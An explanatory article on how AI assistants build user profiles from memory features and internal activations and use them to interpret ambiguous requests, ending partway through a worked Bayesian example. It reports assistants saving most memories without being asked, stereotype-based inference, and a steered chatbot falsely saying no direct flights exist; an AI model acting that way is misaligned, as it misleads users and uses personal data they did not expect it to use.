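# Using inferred user profiles to resolve ambiguous requests without overreach

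## Ambiguous requests and what a user profile can add

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example "Who's on the roster of the giants?" The Giants could be the San Francisco baseball team, the New York football team or the Yomiuri Giants, a baseball team in Tokyo. A correct list for one team is no use to someone who follows another.

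An AI assistant that receives this question can guess which team the person means, or it can ask. It may also be able to consult a user profile, which here means everything the assistant holds about a person, whether the person stated it, the product stored it from past chats or the system inferred it. If the profile shows that the person is a San Francisco Giants fan, they probably want the baseball roster. OpenAI approves of answering directly in that case, but not of giving the same answer without such context. However, a profile may also include the person's illnesses, debts and politics, some of it wrong, and an assistant that consults it to avoid asking a short question can end up using far more information than it needed.

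### Three kinds of ambiguity

The Giants question has an unclear reference because several things share that name. Other requests leave out a detail. "What are some popular colleges in Rochester?" omits the state, and there are Rochesters in both New York and Minnesota. Still other requests are clearly worded but leave the goal or standard unstated. Someone who asks for help with a Valentine's Day card for a husband has not said whether it should be funny or romantic, and a reference source can't supply that preference.

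These types overlap. The Rochester question could also be grouped with the one about the Giants, since two cities share the name Rochester. Researchers also classify ambiguity in different ways. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) uses four types, one of them for questions that leave the perspective open (did the First World War break out in the political sense or the military one?). *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses six, most of them varieties of missing detail, such as the year in "Who was the president?" or the film version in "Who played Annie?" *LHAW* (2026), which covers long tasks with information deliberately removed, uses a coarser division between requests with several valid readings and requests that nobody could carry out without the missing information.

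Whether a profile can resolve an ambiguous request depends on what kind of information is missing. A single fact about a person's circumstances, such as that they live in Minnesota or follow baseball, will usually clarify an unclear reference or fill in a missing detail. When a request leaves out the standard an answer should meet, the profile must include the person's taste or purpose, which is harder to record correctly and may not exist yet. According to *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), people send underspecified queries either to save time or because they are unsure what they need. A profile may contain the answer when the person already knows it and is only saving time, but it can't supply an answer the person hasn't formed yet.

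Estimates of how common ambiguous requests are remain rough. Huang and colleagues ran an automatic classifier over 3,824 questions from four widely used test sets and labelled between 16% and 53% of the questions in each set as underspecified. The classifier agreed with existing labels only about three-quarters of the time, and results from test questions may not hold for chat messages.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on what people leave out. The team collected three junior researchers' conversations with a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long report with citations. They kept the cases in which a researcher rewrote a question after reading the answer. In 176 of these 203 pairs, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of the 176 first questions, 45% lacked limits of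 scope, such as a place or period, 37% lacked exact terminology and 33% lacked preferences about the answer. The study had only three participants, and a sample of rewritten questions cannot show how often first attempts succeed. It does show that people supplied the missing information themselves, but only after an inadequate answer. When the team removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions, missing scope and terminology lowered scores far more consistently than missing preferences did. That seems right for a literature report, but preferences would probably matter more than scope or terminology for a Valentine's card.

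### What reaches the model

An assistant's language model has only its training, which is the same for everyone, and its current input, so information about a particular user normally has to come from the input. OpenAI describes this input as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person typing. The list also includes the assistant's earlier replies and the output of tools such as web search. The user usually sees only their own messages and the replies, and may not know that system or developer messages exist. In a very long chat, the software also cuts the history, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, so the user may be relying on a remark that is no longer in the input.

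A memory feature carries information about a user from one conversation to later ones by adding profile text to this input. Suppose the added text reads "San Francisco Giants fan". Unless the product also records where the text came from, it doesn't show whether the user said this today, said it two years ago, or never said it.

A user profile should distinguish facts by where they came from. A fact the user stated in the present conversation is current and comes directly from them. A fact the user stated in a past chat may be out of date, or it may concern somebody else, such as a nephew who likes the Giants and for whom the user wanted a present. An inferred attribute is something the system concluded that the user did not state. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe two hops, first extracting facts from messages and then deriving conclusions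 from those facts. In their example, a woman asks for help with a short email requesting sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or her relationship with her manager, but a model can plausibly infer something about all three. The second hop can fail even when the first is correct. A system might infer that a user who once asked for directions to the San Francisco ballpark is a Giants fan, when the user went to support the visiting team.

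### Four ways to respond

An assistant can respond to the Giants question in four ways. It can give the San Francisco roster without mentioning any other team. It can give the same roster and say which team it assumed, so that the user can correct it. It can cover several readings, which works well for short answers but badly for full rosters. Or it can ask a clarifying question. The choice depends on how likely each reading is and how bad a wrong guess would be, and a profile changes the likelihoods. OpenAI recommends stating the assumption for Rochester (answer for New York, then offer to switch) and asking a question for the husband's card, reasoning that a completely generic card would hardly advance the conversation.

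By default, language models mostly answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie gave 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten now-dated models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Answer rates were typically above 95%, and even the models most inclined to ask did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged the ambiguous ones, often 60 to 80% of the time. They also flagged many clear questions as ambiguous, so the gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it is real but somewhat smaller than these figures suggest.

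They also found that the models asked for clarification even less often when the input included relevant Wikipedia passages, a result that bears more directly on profiles. A line about the user differs from a Wikipedia passage, but extra material in the input may lead a model to treat a question as settled when it hasn't been.

The habit persists in newer systems. Wen and colleagues tested three research agents, one of them GPT-5.4 with search tools, and all three most often proceeded without acknowledging that the request was missing information. When an agent did acknowledge a gap, it usually stated an assumption and carried on. The answers drifted from what the full question had asked for, but the accuracy of their citations did not change significantly. A user who checks the sources of such a report could therefore easily miss that it answers a different question.

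### When the use of a profile becomes overreach

Overreach is any use of a profile beyond settling what the user meant, or any use that rests on evidence the assistant should not have relied on. Four questions help to identify it:

1. Does the information bear on this request?
2. Is it evidence about this person, or about a group the person belongs to?
3. Would the user expect the assistant to use it here?
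4. Does it settle what the user meant, or does it change what the assistant tells the user?

A saved note that the user follows the San Francisco Giants is relevant to the roster question but not to a request for a wedding speech. If an assistant works baseball into the speech anyway, that is over-personalization, the use of true information where it does not matter to the request.

Now suppose the profile contains nothing about sport and records only that the user lives in New York. New Yorkers who mention the Giants may well mean the football team more often than not, but this user may have arrived from Tokyo last year. Using beliefs about a group to fill a gap about a person is stereotype-based inference. The line is not perfectly sharp, since the address is a fact about the individual. But the step from address to team relies on a belief about New Yorkers, and the assistant has no evidence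 that it holds for this user.

Relevant personal information can still be unwelcome. An assistant might have inferred the user's team from a conversation about a custody dispute, in which the user mentioned taking a daughter to games in San Francisco. Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. The participants reacted with more curiosity than distress. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them, or when it was correct but they did not expect or want the system to use it. People willing to give researchers their chat histories may be more relaxed than most, so the study probably overstates how comfortable users are in general. That would not affect the distinction participants drew between whether an inference is correct and whether its use is acceptable.

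The last question is the hardest to apply. Picking the San Francisco team settles what the user meant. Leaving the injured players off the list because the profile suggests that this user dislikes bad news changes what the user learns about the team, and doing so without the user's knowledge is steering. With the husband's card, interpreting the request is harder to separate from shaping the answer, because deciding whether the card should be funny also decides much of what goes into it. Legitimate help is therefore hardest to distinguish from overreach when a request leaves its goal or standard unstated.

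### Two early systems

Programs modelled their users decades before today's AI assistants existed. The *Preface* to a 1988 volume on user modelling lists Grundy, a program that recommended novels, as one of two candidates for the birth of the field. Elaine Rich, who wrote Grundy, began *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979) with an ambiguous request. Someone tells a librarian that they are interested in China and would like some books, and the right books depend on whether this is a child, a prospective tourist or a scholar of Eastern thought. A librarian forms an impression of the person and asks a few questions. Rich wanted a computer to do something similar with as few questions as possible, partly because questions take time and partly because people describe themselves unreliably.

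Grundy used explicit stereotypes, about 90 of them by the end of testing. Each listed a set of traits, with a value for each trait and a rating from 0 to 1,000 for how confidently the stereotype predicted it. Certain events triggered a stereotype. In the sample dialogue, a new user types the name John Greene, and "John" activates the stereotype MAN, which predicts a taste for suspense and fast plots and a dislike of romance. He then describes himself in single words, one of which is "jewish". From that word Grundy infers liberal politics and an interest in religion, and it suggests a novel about a young woman who almost becomes a nun. When he declines, Grundy asks about its possible errors one at a time. His answer to the fourth question shows that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God, and Grundy corrects the entry.

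Rich tried the program on 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 novels that Grundy chose with the user model (72%), against 54 of 114 chosen at random (47%). Grundy used the profile both to infer which book the user wanted and to select which of its features to mention, favoring those it predicted the user would like. The random books came with randomly chosen features. The advantage may therefore come partly from better books and partly from more persuasive descriptions, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

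She also acknowledged the other weakness. Ten users fitted stereotypes that predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of them had it. The tenth, who matched three of those stereotypes, definitely did not. Grundy at least stored the reasons for each entry, so it could look for the faulty reason. Monteiro and colleagues point out that users of current assistants rarely see what a system has inferred about them, let alone why.

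In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), published twenty years after Grundy, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research considered when software should act on a guess. His twelve principles include weighing the benefits and risks of acting under uncertainty, using dialogue to resolve the uncertainties that matter, and limiting the harm from poor guesses. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to the Outlook email program that read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. When the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. In a middle range it asked the user, and when the probability was high it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. Users could set both thresholds.

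LookOut drew its evidence from the email on the screen and from how people, eventually including the user, had handled earlier messages. It did not need to infer what sort of person the user was. Horvitz also designed it to still help when it was uncertain, by what he described as "doing less" but doing it correctly. If the program could not work out the day and time of a proposed meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the rest to the user.

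## How assistants build a profile of their user

LookOut could rely on the email on the screen, but a general assistant gets questions on every subject, and the fact needed to clarify one may be in a conversation from months earlier. Memory features are meant to make such facts available to the assistant.

A language model also forms a profile of its user without any memory feature. As it processes a conversation, its internal activations come to encode information about the user (a latent user representation), including some that the user never stated. Users can read and delete at least part of a stored memory, but the memory settings of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini give them no access to the latent representation.

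### ChatGPT: from saved notes to background synthesis

OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and launched it that April. *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2024) describes this memory as a list of short notes. Users could ask ChatGPT to save a note, or the model could pick up details by itself. In one example, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish and later asks for help with the child's birthday card without saying what should be on it. ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat.

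The model wrote these notes during the conversation, usually in response to a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". Anything it did not write down was unavailable in later chats, and the notes went out of date. The notes were stored separately from the chats, so deleting a conversation did not delete them. In September 2024, after feedback from testers, OpenAI added a "Memory updated" notice that let users open the list of notes.

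In April 2025, ChatGPT also started drawing on past chats from which it had saved no notes. OpenAI now calls this the first version of "dreaming", a background process that goes through many conversations and writes a memory from them. A passing remark could enter the profile without the user asking for it to be remembered. OpenAI kept the saved notes because the background process was not good enough to replace them.

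OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced ChatGPT's rebuilt memory system in June 2026. The system is built on background synthesis and revises what it has written, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants take-out tonight from somewhere still open but doesn't say where they are. ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore if its memory is stale, and places near the user's home in California if it is current. The stale memory is arguably worse than none, since without a stored location ChatGPT might have asked where the user was.

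In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy so that automatic flash exposure will work with "my underwater photography setup", without naming the equipment. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a checklist for several camera systems, and the user has to work out which parts fit. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two flash units, then recommends a compatible trigger. Because ChatGPT starts by stating what equipment it assumes the user has, a user who has since sold the camera can correct it. OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, and the gains it reports in recall, following preferences and staying current over time come from its own evaluations.

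Assistants also draw on a wider range of material than before. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page updated in late October 2026, lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions (directions the user writes for the assistant), uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as sources, depending on plan and region. ChatGPT searches this material only when personal context seems likely to improve the response. It may also use the profile to word a web search, for example by adding the user's city or diet to a query about restaurants. In that case, ChatGPT has used the profile to interpret part of the request before it sees any search results.

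It is less clear exactly what text the model receives. LLMrefs' *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, a software vendor's blog post, reconstructs the input as it stood before the June 2026 rebuild. General instructions came first, followed by session data (device, approximate location, time zone), stored facts about the user, brief notes on recent chats and finally the current conversation. OpenAI has not confirmed this order, and its descriptions of the new system don't specify how much of the synthesized memory accompanies each message.

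### What ChatGPT users can see and delete

ChatGPT shows users a memory summary, which The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes as a page with categories such as work, hobbies, travel and education. Users can correct the summary, add to it or mark an item "Don't mention this again". A list of the chats, files or emails that contributed to an answer may also appear below it. OpenAI says the summary may omit details that are less relevant, don't suit a summary or come from sources not displayed individually. The source list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

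Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* contrasts the old list, which the user managed, with the new profile, which the system writes. The article argues that a wrong fact the user stated is easy to find and delete, while a wrong assumption is much harder to see and can affect every later answer. That argument is sound, but the article overstates how much control users had before, because the model wrote nearly all of the old notes too, as the studies below found. Users have mainly lost the ability to see each note as a separate item. OpenAI still lets some of them switch back to the old list.

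Deleting a fact takes several steps because it can be stored in several places. Suppose a user wants ChatGPT to stop treating them as a Giants fan. Choosing "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but doesn't delete the source. To remove the fact, the user has to delete both the saved note and the chat about baseball tickets, because deleting one doesn't delete the other. They also have to correct the summary, check archived chats and files, and disconnect any app that holds the ticket receipt. Switching memory off does not delete past chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user switches it on again. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

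A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can still use existing ones unless the user chooses the unpersonalized option before starting. In 2024, temporary chats did not use memory at all.

### Claude's topic files and Gemini's searches

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a more visible form of storage for the company's assistant, Claude. The memory consists of short files, one per topic, that users can read, edit or delete. Claude now updates the files during a chat, whereas it previously summarized conversations after they ended. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, the next conversation starts from the new date. By default, the files exclude sensitive topics such as health and religion.

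Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer work tasks, uses the same files. If a user asks there for an update for "my manager", Claude can use the manager's name and preferred style that the user mentioned in an ordinary chat. If the file still has the company's old name, that mistake will also appear in both products until someone corrects it, but a single correction fixes both.

Google's Gemini relies more on looking things up when a question arrives. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a feature that connects the assistant to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube history and past searches, with these connections off by default. If a user asks for restaurants near "my hotel" on "my upcoming trip", Gemini searches recent emails for the booking to identify the hotel and the trip. It then checks earlier restaurant reservations and saved places for signs of the user's tastes,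 and uses what it finds to recommend restaurants.

Gemini 3, the model behind the feature at its launch in January 2026, could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words), but a user's emails and photos can amount to many times that. Google therefore selects and condenses the pieces that seem relevant to the request, a method it calls context packing.

Looking things up has an advantage over using a prewritten summary because a booking email includes a date and a sender, unlike a summary line such as "enjoys seafood". But it is harder for users to check in advance, because reading every email in the account won't show them what Gemini will infer. Google acknowledges that these inferences can be wrong, such as when Gemini mistakes a gift receipt for evidence of the buyer's own taste.

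### What real memory stores contain

The best evidence on what assistants record about their users concerns ChatGPT's older saved notes. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular users, most of them in Europe or the United States. The participants had obtained their ChatGPT records under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to researchers.

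ChatGPT saved each memory by calling a program named the bio tool, which left a standard confirmation message in the record. The team searched for these messages and traced each one to the saved memory and the user message that had prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 65 of the 80 participants.

An explicit request, such as a message containing "remember" or "add to memory", preceded 84 of the memories, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request. The search may have missed some requests, because the paper's trigger terms are in English and 48 of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Even if the true number of requests were twice as high, more than 90% of the memories would still be automatic.

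The team had GPT-4o label the content of each memory. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of memories and the specially protected kinds, most often health data, in 7%. These shares are approximate, because its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

GPT-4o also labelled 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, and it agreed with the annotators on this label 93% of the time. The category covers fears and loneliness, but also preferences, plans and gaps in knowledge, so it would include a note that someone had just learned what a Gantt chart is. Desires, which include ordinary preferences and goals, appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, and emotions in 14%. Such notes could help with requests that leave a preference unstated, like the one for a Valentine's card.

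The paper describes 84% of memories as grounded in what users had said, but this figure is the average share of a memory's words that also appeared in the user's context. That context included earlier memories, so an early mistake could make a later one look well supported. When the team compared each memory only with the message that triggered it, the overlap fell to 47%. Shared words are also weak evidence that a claim is true. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana". The band's name appears in both, but the user had not expressed an opinion of the band and might have been making a playlist for somebody else.

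In a more informative test, GPT-4o judged whether each memory followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some memories probably received low ratings because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. The inferred memories were saved in the same form as those that recorded a user's own words.

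Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate how ChatGPT writes memories and to warn users what a message might reveal. Their system can reword the message, for example by turning "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a general question about strategies for quitting. By the team's measures, over 94% of the reworded messages kept the original intent but no longer tied the sensitive fact to the user. An assistant that received only the general question would have less information for interpreting the same person's later ambiguous requests.

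Garimella's larger but rougher analysis, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 users, including people in India, Brazil and Pakistan. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. GPT-5 assigned all the labels, which were spot-checked but not systematically compared with human judgement, and Garimella calls the work a first pass. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the share of memories apparently saved without a request is close to that in the smaller study.

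Garimella also found that about 5.8% of the memories contained identifying information about other people, such as children, spouses, colleagues and doctors. Such facts can help when a user writes "my son" or "my boss", but they also increase the risk that the assistant will attribute one person's tastes or troubles to another.

Both studies describe the old notes, not the summaries that ChatGPT has synthesized since June 2026. Those summaries draw on more material, and outsiders cannot simply count them line by line.

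### How a probe reads an attribute from activations

The latent user representation consists of numbers. A language model turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. These lists are the model's activations. A pattern across many of the numbers may correspond to the user's age, though no single number does.

A linear probe is a small classifier that estimates a user trait from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. With x for the activations and θ for the weights, the probability that the user is, for example, over 64 is 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x)). Researchers find the weights by training the probe on conversations for which they already know the user's trait, without changing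 the language model.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues describe TalkTuner, an early application to chatbot users. They built the prototype on the open model Llama-2-Chat-13B to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. No suitable set of labelled conversations existed, so they generated 13,900 by having language models play users with given attributes. They added an unfinished sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained probes on the 5,120 activations at its last token. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations kept out of training. They had told the language models to make the attribute show, so real users should be harder to read.

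Nineteen people then tried TalkTuner, which displayed the readings beside the chat. After six turns, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A display that always showed an adult woman with a college education would probably have scored higher with this group, at about 86%. All nineteen held degrees, seventeen were between 18 and 34, and the dashboard used categories as broad as "adult (18–64)" and "college and beyond". The readings were also less accurate for women than for men.

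Even when the dashboard was wrong about a user, it could help explain the chatbot's answers. One task was to ask for advice on what to wear to a friend's birthday party, a request that doesn't specify men's or women's clothes. The chatbot recommended dresses to a male participant who had not mentioned his gender, and he saw that the dashboard listed him as female.

### Changing the activations to change the answer

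TalkTuner also let users overrule a reading. While the model generates its answer, the system changes the activations x to x + Nv, where v is a fixed direction associated with an attribute and N sets the strength. Researchers call this activation steering, which means that someone outside the model alters its internal state. It is unrelated to the steering of users defined in the previous section.

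To test the method, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, for each attribute. They generated two answers to each question, shifting the activations towards one group for the first and towards a contrasting group for the second, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its group. GPT-4 was right in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the attribute.

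These results came from a second set of probes, which the team trained on the end of the user's message. The directions from the original probes worked less well, at 80% to 93%, even though those probes detected the attributes slightly more accurately. The pattern that best detects an attribute is evidently not always the one that most affects the answer.

Some of the effects went beyond style. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first described both direct and connecting flights. After the user's profile was shifted towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. A user planning a ten-day trip to the Maldives made the same change on the dashboard and got an eight-day itinerary.

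### Extracting a compact user model

TalkTuner trained its probes on invented users. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a mixture of real conversations and adversarial prompts. It also changes the target to the attributes the model itself assigns to a user, whether or not they are correct.

The procedure uses two copies of one language model and leaves the weights of both unchanged.

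1. The researchers give the model a conversation and put multiple-choice questions to it about the user, for example whether the user's education ended at school or at university. They record the probability of each option, averaged over several wordings and orders. The paper calls the result the model's belief.
2. They take the activations h that the conversation alone produces in the first copy, and compress them into 128 numbers with a trained matrix A, so that v = Ah.
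3. The second copy gets the question without the conversation. A second trained matrix, B, adds the 128 numbers to its activations, which become h′ + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the recorded probabilities as closely as possible.

The second copy has no access to the conversation, so all its information about the user comes through the 128 numbers. These numbers form a compact user model that the researchers can read with linear probes and edit.

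The training data consisted of about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts, which added kinds of user that are rare in ordinary chats. The 13 user attributes include gender, continent, education, income, political orientation, trust in AI, emotional state and whether the user wants the truth or confirmation. In the table, "answers changed" is the share of the model's multiple-choice answers about the user that changed after an edit.

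| Model | Probe accuracy, 128 numbers | Probe accuracy, full activations | Answers changed, editing the 128 numbers | Answers changed, editing full activations | Answers changed, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 80% | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75% | 79% | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 76% | 80% | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The compression loses little of the information that a probe can recover, and it makes the user model much easier to edit, especially in Llama. But in Llama, editing one attribute also changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average.

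Accuracy here means the probe's agreement with the model's own multiple-choice answer. If a model classified every user as a European man, a probe that always output "European man" would score perfectly. The team found something close to this in the average user vector, which decoded as male, European, middle-income and apolitical in all three models, though with low confidence.

"Belief" may also be the wrong word. The model has to choose an answer to a multiple-choice question, and it may have had no settled view of the user's income until the researchers asked. When they changed the wording and the order of the options, the model gave the same answer only 72% to 78% of the time. Holmov and colleagues accept that the results may depend on how they ask.

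Their comparison with simpler probes is still useful. They trained probes on artificial prompts that open with a statement such as "I don't have much money". These probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.34. On the mixture of real conversations and adversarial prompts, they scored only 0.39 to 0.43, against 0.70 to 0.72 for probes trained on that mixture. The test favours the second group because those probes were trained on the same kind of label. But the gap is still a good reason to distrust high scores from constructed chats, including TalkTuner's, as a guide to how well a probe works on real people.

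### Why a successful probe is not enough

A conversation about playground games contains evidence that the user is a child. Activations detailed enough to let the model continue the conversation will probably preserve that evidence, and a probe can then recover it. But the model may not use it when the same user asks for the boiling point of water. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) notes that the probes in earlier work show that information about an attribute is present, but not whether it affects the answer.

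Adding the pattern for an attribute, as TalkTuner does, shows that a shift in that direction can change the answer, but the shift may be far larger than any that an ordinary conversation produces. Testing whether the ordinary answer depended on the attribute requires removing the pattern and seeing what changes.

Yan and colleagues did this with matched conversations written by GPT-4o. In one version, each user turn contained a cue associated with an age group, a gender or a race, without naming it. In the other, neutral phrases replaced the cues. Both versions ended with the same request for five films, without specifying what kind. The team compared the recommendations of five open models across 50 scenarios for each group.

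Cues suggesting that the user was a child significantly changed film recommendations in all five models, but cues suggesting an adult did so in only two. Recommendations tended to change more when the cues altered a model's activations more, with correlations as high as 0.87 but close to zero in many of the weak cases.

The researchers ran the removal test on three of the models, using conversations that contained two kinds of cue at once. They replaced the activations h with h − αv(v·h), where v is the direction for one attribute and α = 1 removes the part of h along v exactly. The share of films associated with the targeted attribute fell significantly in 7 of 18 tests, and in 3 of those 7 the share associated with the other attribute did not change. The clearest case was Mistral-7B, where removing the gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 17 percentage points and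 left the share of race-associated films almost unchanged.

The answers depended on the attribute's direction in some tests, but in most the researchers could not show that they did. Even the positive results don't quite show the effect of removal alone, because the researchers tried values of α up to 5 and reported the most effective one, and any value above 1 reverses the pattern as well as deleting it. The experiment also cannot separate the user's age from the subject of the chat. Talk of playgrounds might lead to children's films because the model represents the user as a child, or because the films continue the topic. The paper acknowledges this and does not claim that the models first infer who the user is.

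### Why deleting memories leaves the latent profile in place

The Giants fan might delete every saved memory, open an unpersonalized temporary chat, mention catching a train to the ballpark in San Francisco, and then ask who is on the roster. The model has no stored notes about the fan, but its activations can still represent the likely city, the sport, and perhaps an income or age. It infers these from the words in the chat, using associations learned in training. Deleting a memory removes some text from the model's input but doesn't change its ability to make these inferences.

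Stored notes also affect the model's latent representation of the user. For example, a note that the user teaches kindergarten enters the input as text, and the resulting activations may encode a guess about the user's gender or salary that appears in no note. Someone could check the memory summary, find every line correct, and still not discover the guess.

Activations do not carry over from one conversation to the next. But if the product keeps the transcript and later puts parts of it back into the input, the model can form much the same representation of the user again.

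Telling a model to ignore demographics is unreliable, at least in small models. When Yan and colleagues tried it, the instruction was generally less effective than editing the model's activations, and in Mistral it sometimes moved the recommendations towards the group that the cues suggested.

All of these experiments used open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters, because probing requires access to a model's activations. Outside researchers do not have that access to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so the size of the effect in those products is unknown. Their developers could measure it and show users the result. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) found that most existing interfaces to model internals serve expert auditors and few serve ordinary users.

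Unusually, TalkTuner showed users the chatbot's model of them, and study participants mostly liked it. They rated their wish to see the model at 6.1 out of 7 on average, although five of the nineteen found it uncomfortable to watch a chatbot estimate who they were. One woman said that if the model was there anyway, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

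## Deciding whether to answer, state an assumption or ask

A stored note or an inferred attribute rarely settles what a request means, so the assistant still has to decide whether the most likely reading is probable enough to act on. It can estimate the probability of each reading with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, and then compare the drawbacks of answering, stating an assumption and asking.

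### Combining the words with the profile

For an ambiguous request, the rule is:

P(meaning | words, profile) ∝ P(words | meaning, profile) × P(meaning | profile)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. "Meaning" is a possible reading of the request, "words" is the request as the user typed it, and "profile" is the user profile. The term on the left is the probability of a reading given both the request and the profile. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual probabilities, the assistant multiplies the two terms on the right for each reading, then divides each product by the sum of all the products.

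The last term, called the prior, is the probability that this user would want to ask about a given team, before they have typed anything. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that they would choose these words if they meant that team. A profile can affect both. A San Francisco fan asks about San Francisco more often, and probably calls the team just "the giants", but would write "New York" on the rare occasions they want the football team.

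The likelihood also prevents the profile from overriding the request. If the same fan asks for the roster of the New York Giants, the probability of those words given the San Francisco reading is close to zero, so the product is too, however strong the prior.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to assistants with memory, to help keep irrelevant memories out of their answers. A language model cannot easily estimate how likely a user would be to choose certain words, so the method has the model write the request it would expect under each possible intent. It then ranks the intents by how closely these requests match the real one. If the user could have asked for something much more clearly, they probably wanted something else.

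### The Rational Speech Act model

The idea comes from what researchers now call the Rational Speech Act model. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, described how a listener can work out which object a speaker means by assuming that the speaker chooses informative words:

P(r | w, C) = P(w | r, C) P(r) / Σ P(w | r′, C) P(r′)

Here r is the object the speaker means, w is the word they use, and C is the context, the set of objects in view. The sum over every object r′ in C makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for requests has the same form, with readings in place of objects and the user's profile as part of the context.

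The model gives the probability that a speaker chooses a word as P(w | r, C) = (1/|w|) / Σ (1/|w′|), where |w| is the number of objects the word could describe and the sum runs over all words w′ that are true of the intended object. A speaker is thus more likely to use a word that fits few objects than one that fits many.

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) illustrates this with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and a speaker who may say only one word. Suppose the speaker says "blue". In the model, a speaker who meant the blue circle would say "blue" only one time in three, because they could have said "circle", which fits only that object. A speaker who meant the blue square would say "blue" half the time, because "blue" and "square" each fit two objects. A listener who thought the objects equally likely beforehand should therefore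 take the absence of "circle" as evidence for the blue square, giving it a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

This speaker rule is a special case of P(w | r, C) ∝ e^(αU), where the utility U of a word is its informativeness minus the effort of saying it, and α sets how strictly the speaker prefers the best word. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and assumed that all words take equal effort. In typed requests, some words take more effort than others, which helps explain why people leave out "San Francisco".

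Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom saw three objects and placed bets. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group of 263 bet on which object a speaker meant by a given word. The remaining 276 also bet on the object, but knew only that the speaker had used a word unfamiliar to them as participants. Their bets served as the prior and had almost no correlation with the second group's bets (0.19). When the researchers combined the prior with the likelihood, the correlation rose to 0.99, or 0.87 after they removed the cases where the model predicted 0% or 100%.

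That is a very close fit, but the problem was easy because the experimenters had listed every possible meaning and measured the prior by asking several hundred people. An assistant can't poll several hundred people about what one user has in mind, so it has to use a profile instead, which is much less reliable.

### The Giants question in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, before consulting the profile, an assistant gives the San Francisco reading a probability of 0.40, New York 0.50 and Tokyo 0.10. It then finds a memory that the user once asked about San Francisco baseball. Of the people who mean the San Francisco team, 60% would have such a memory, compared with 5% of those who mean either of the other teams.

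| Reading | Before the memory | Chance of this memory | Product | After the memory |
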